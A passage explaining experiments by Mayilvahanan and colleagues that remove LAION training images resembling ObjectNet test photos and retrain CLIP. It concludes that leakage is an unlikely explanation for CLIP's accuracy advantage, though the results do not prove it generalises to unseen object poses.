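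Training images that resemble the test photographs are harder to rule out than copies. For each ObjectNet photograph, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every image from their LAION training data that was even more similar to the photograph. This removed 266,025 of about 201 million images. When they retrained CLIP from scratch, its ObjectNet accuracy went from 43.99% to 43.73%. Removing images that resembled other test sets changed ObjectNet accuracy by up to 1.3 points, so a change of 0.26 points is well within the ordinary variation between training runs.

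In a second series without ImageNet's images, the same procedure lowered the score by 2.0 points, from 44.80% to 42.80%. But removing images that resembled ImageNet's validation set lowered it by just as much, so the loss was probably not specific to removing images that resembled ObjectNet's.

These experiments make leakage an unlikely explanation for CLIP's advantage, at least for the smaller model the group trained, but they do not show that CLIP can recognise an object in a kind of pose it has never seen. The procedure removed only images closer to ObjectNet than anything in ImageNet, and for the six test sets LAION still held 5 to 20 times as many images as ImageNet just outside that limit. Those images could include many plates on beds and chairs lying on their sides. To test the stronger claim, researchers would need a reliable way to identify household objects in unusual positions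 and would have to remove all of them from the training data.
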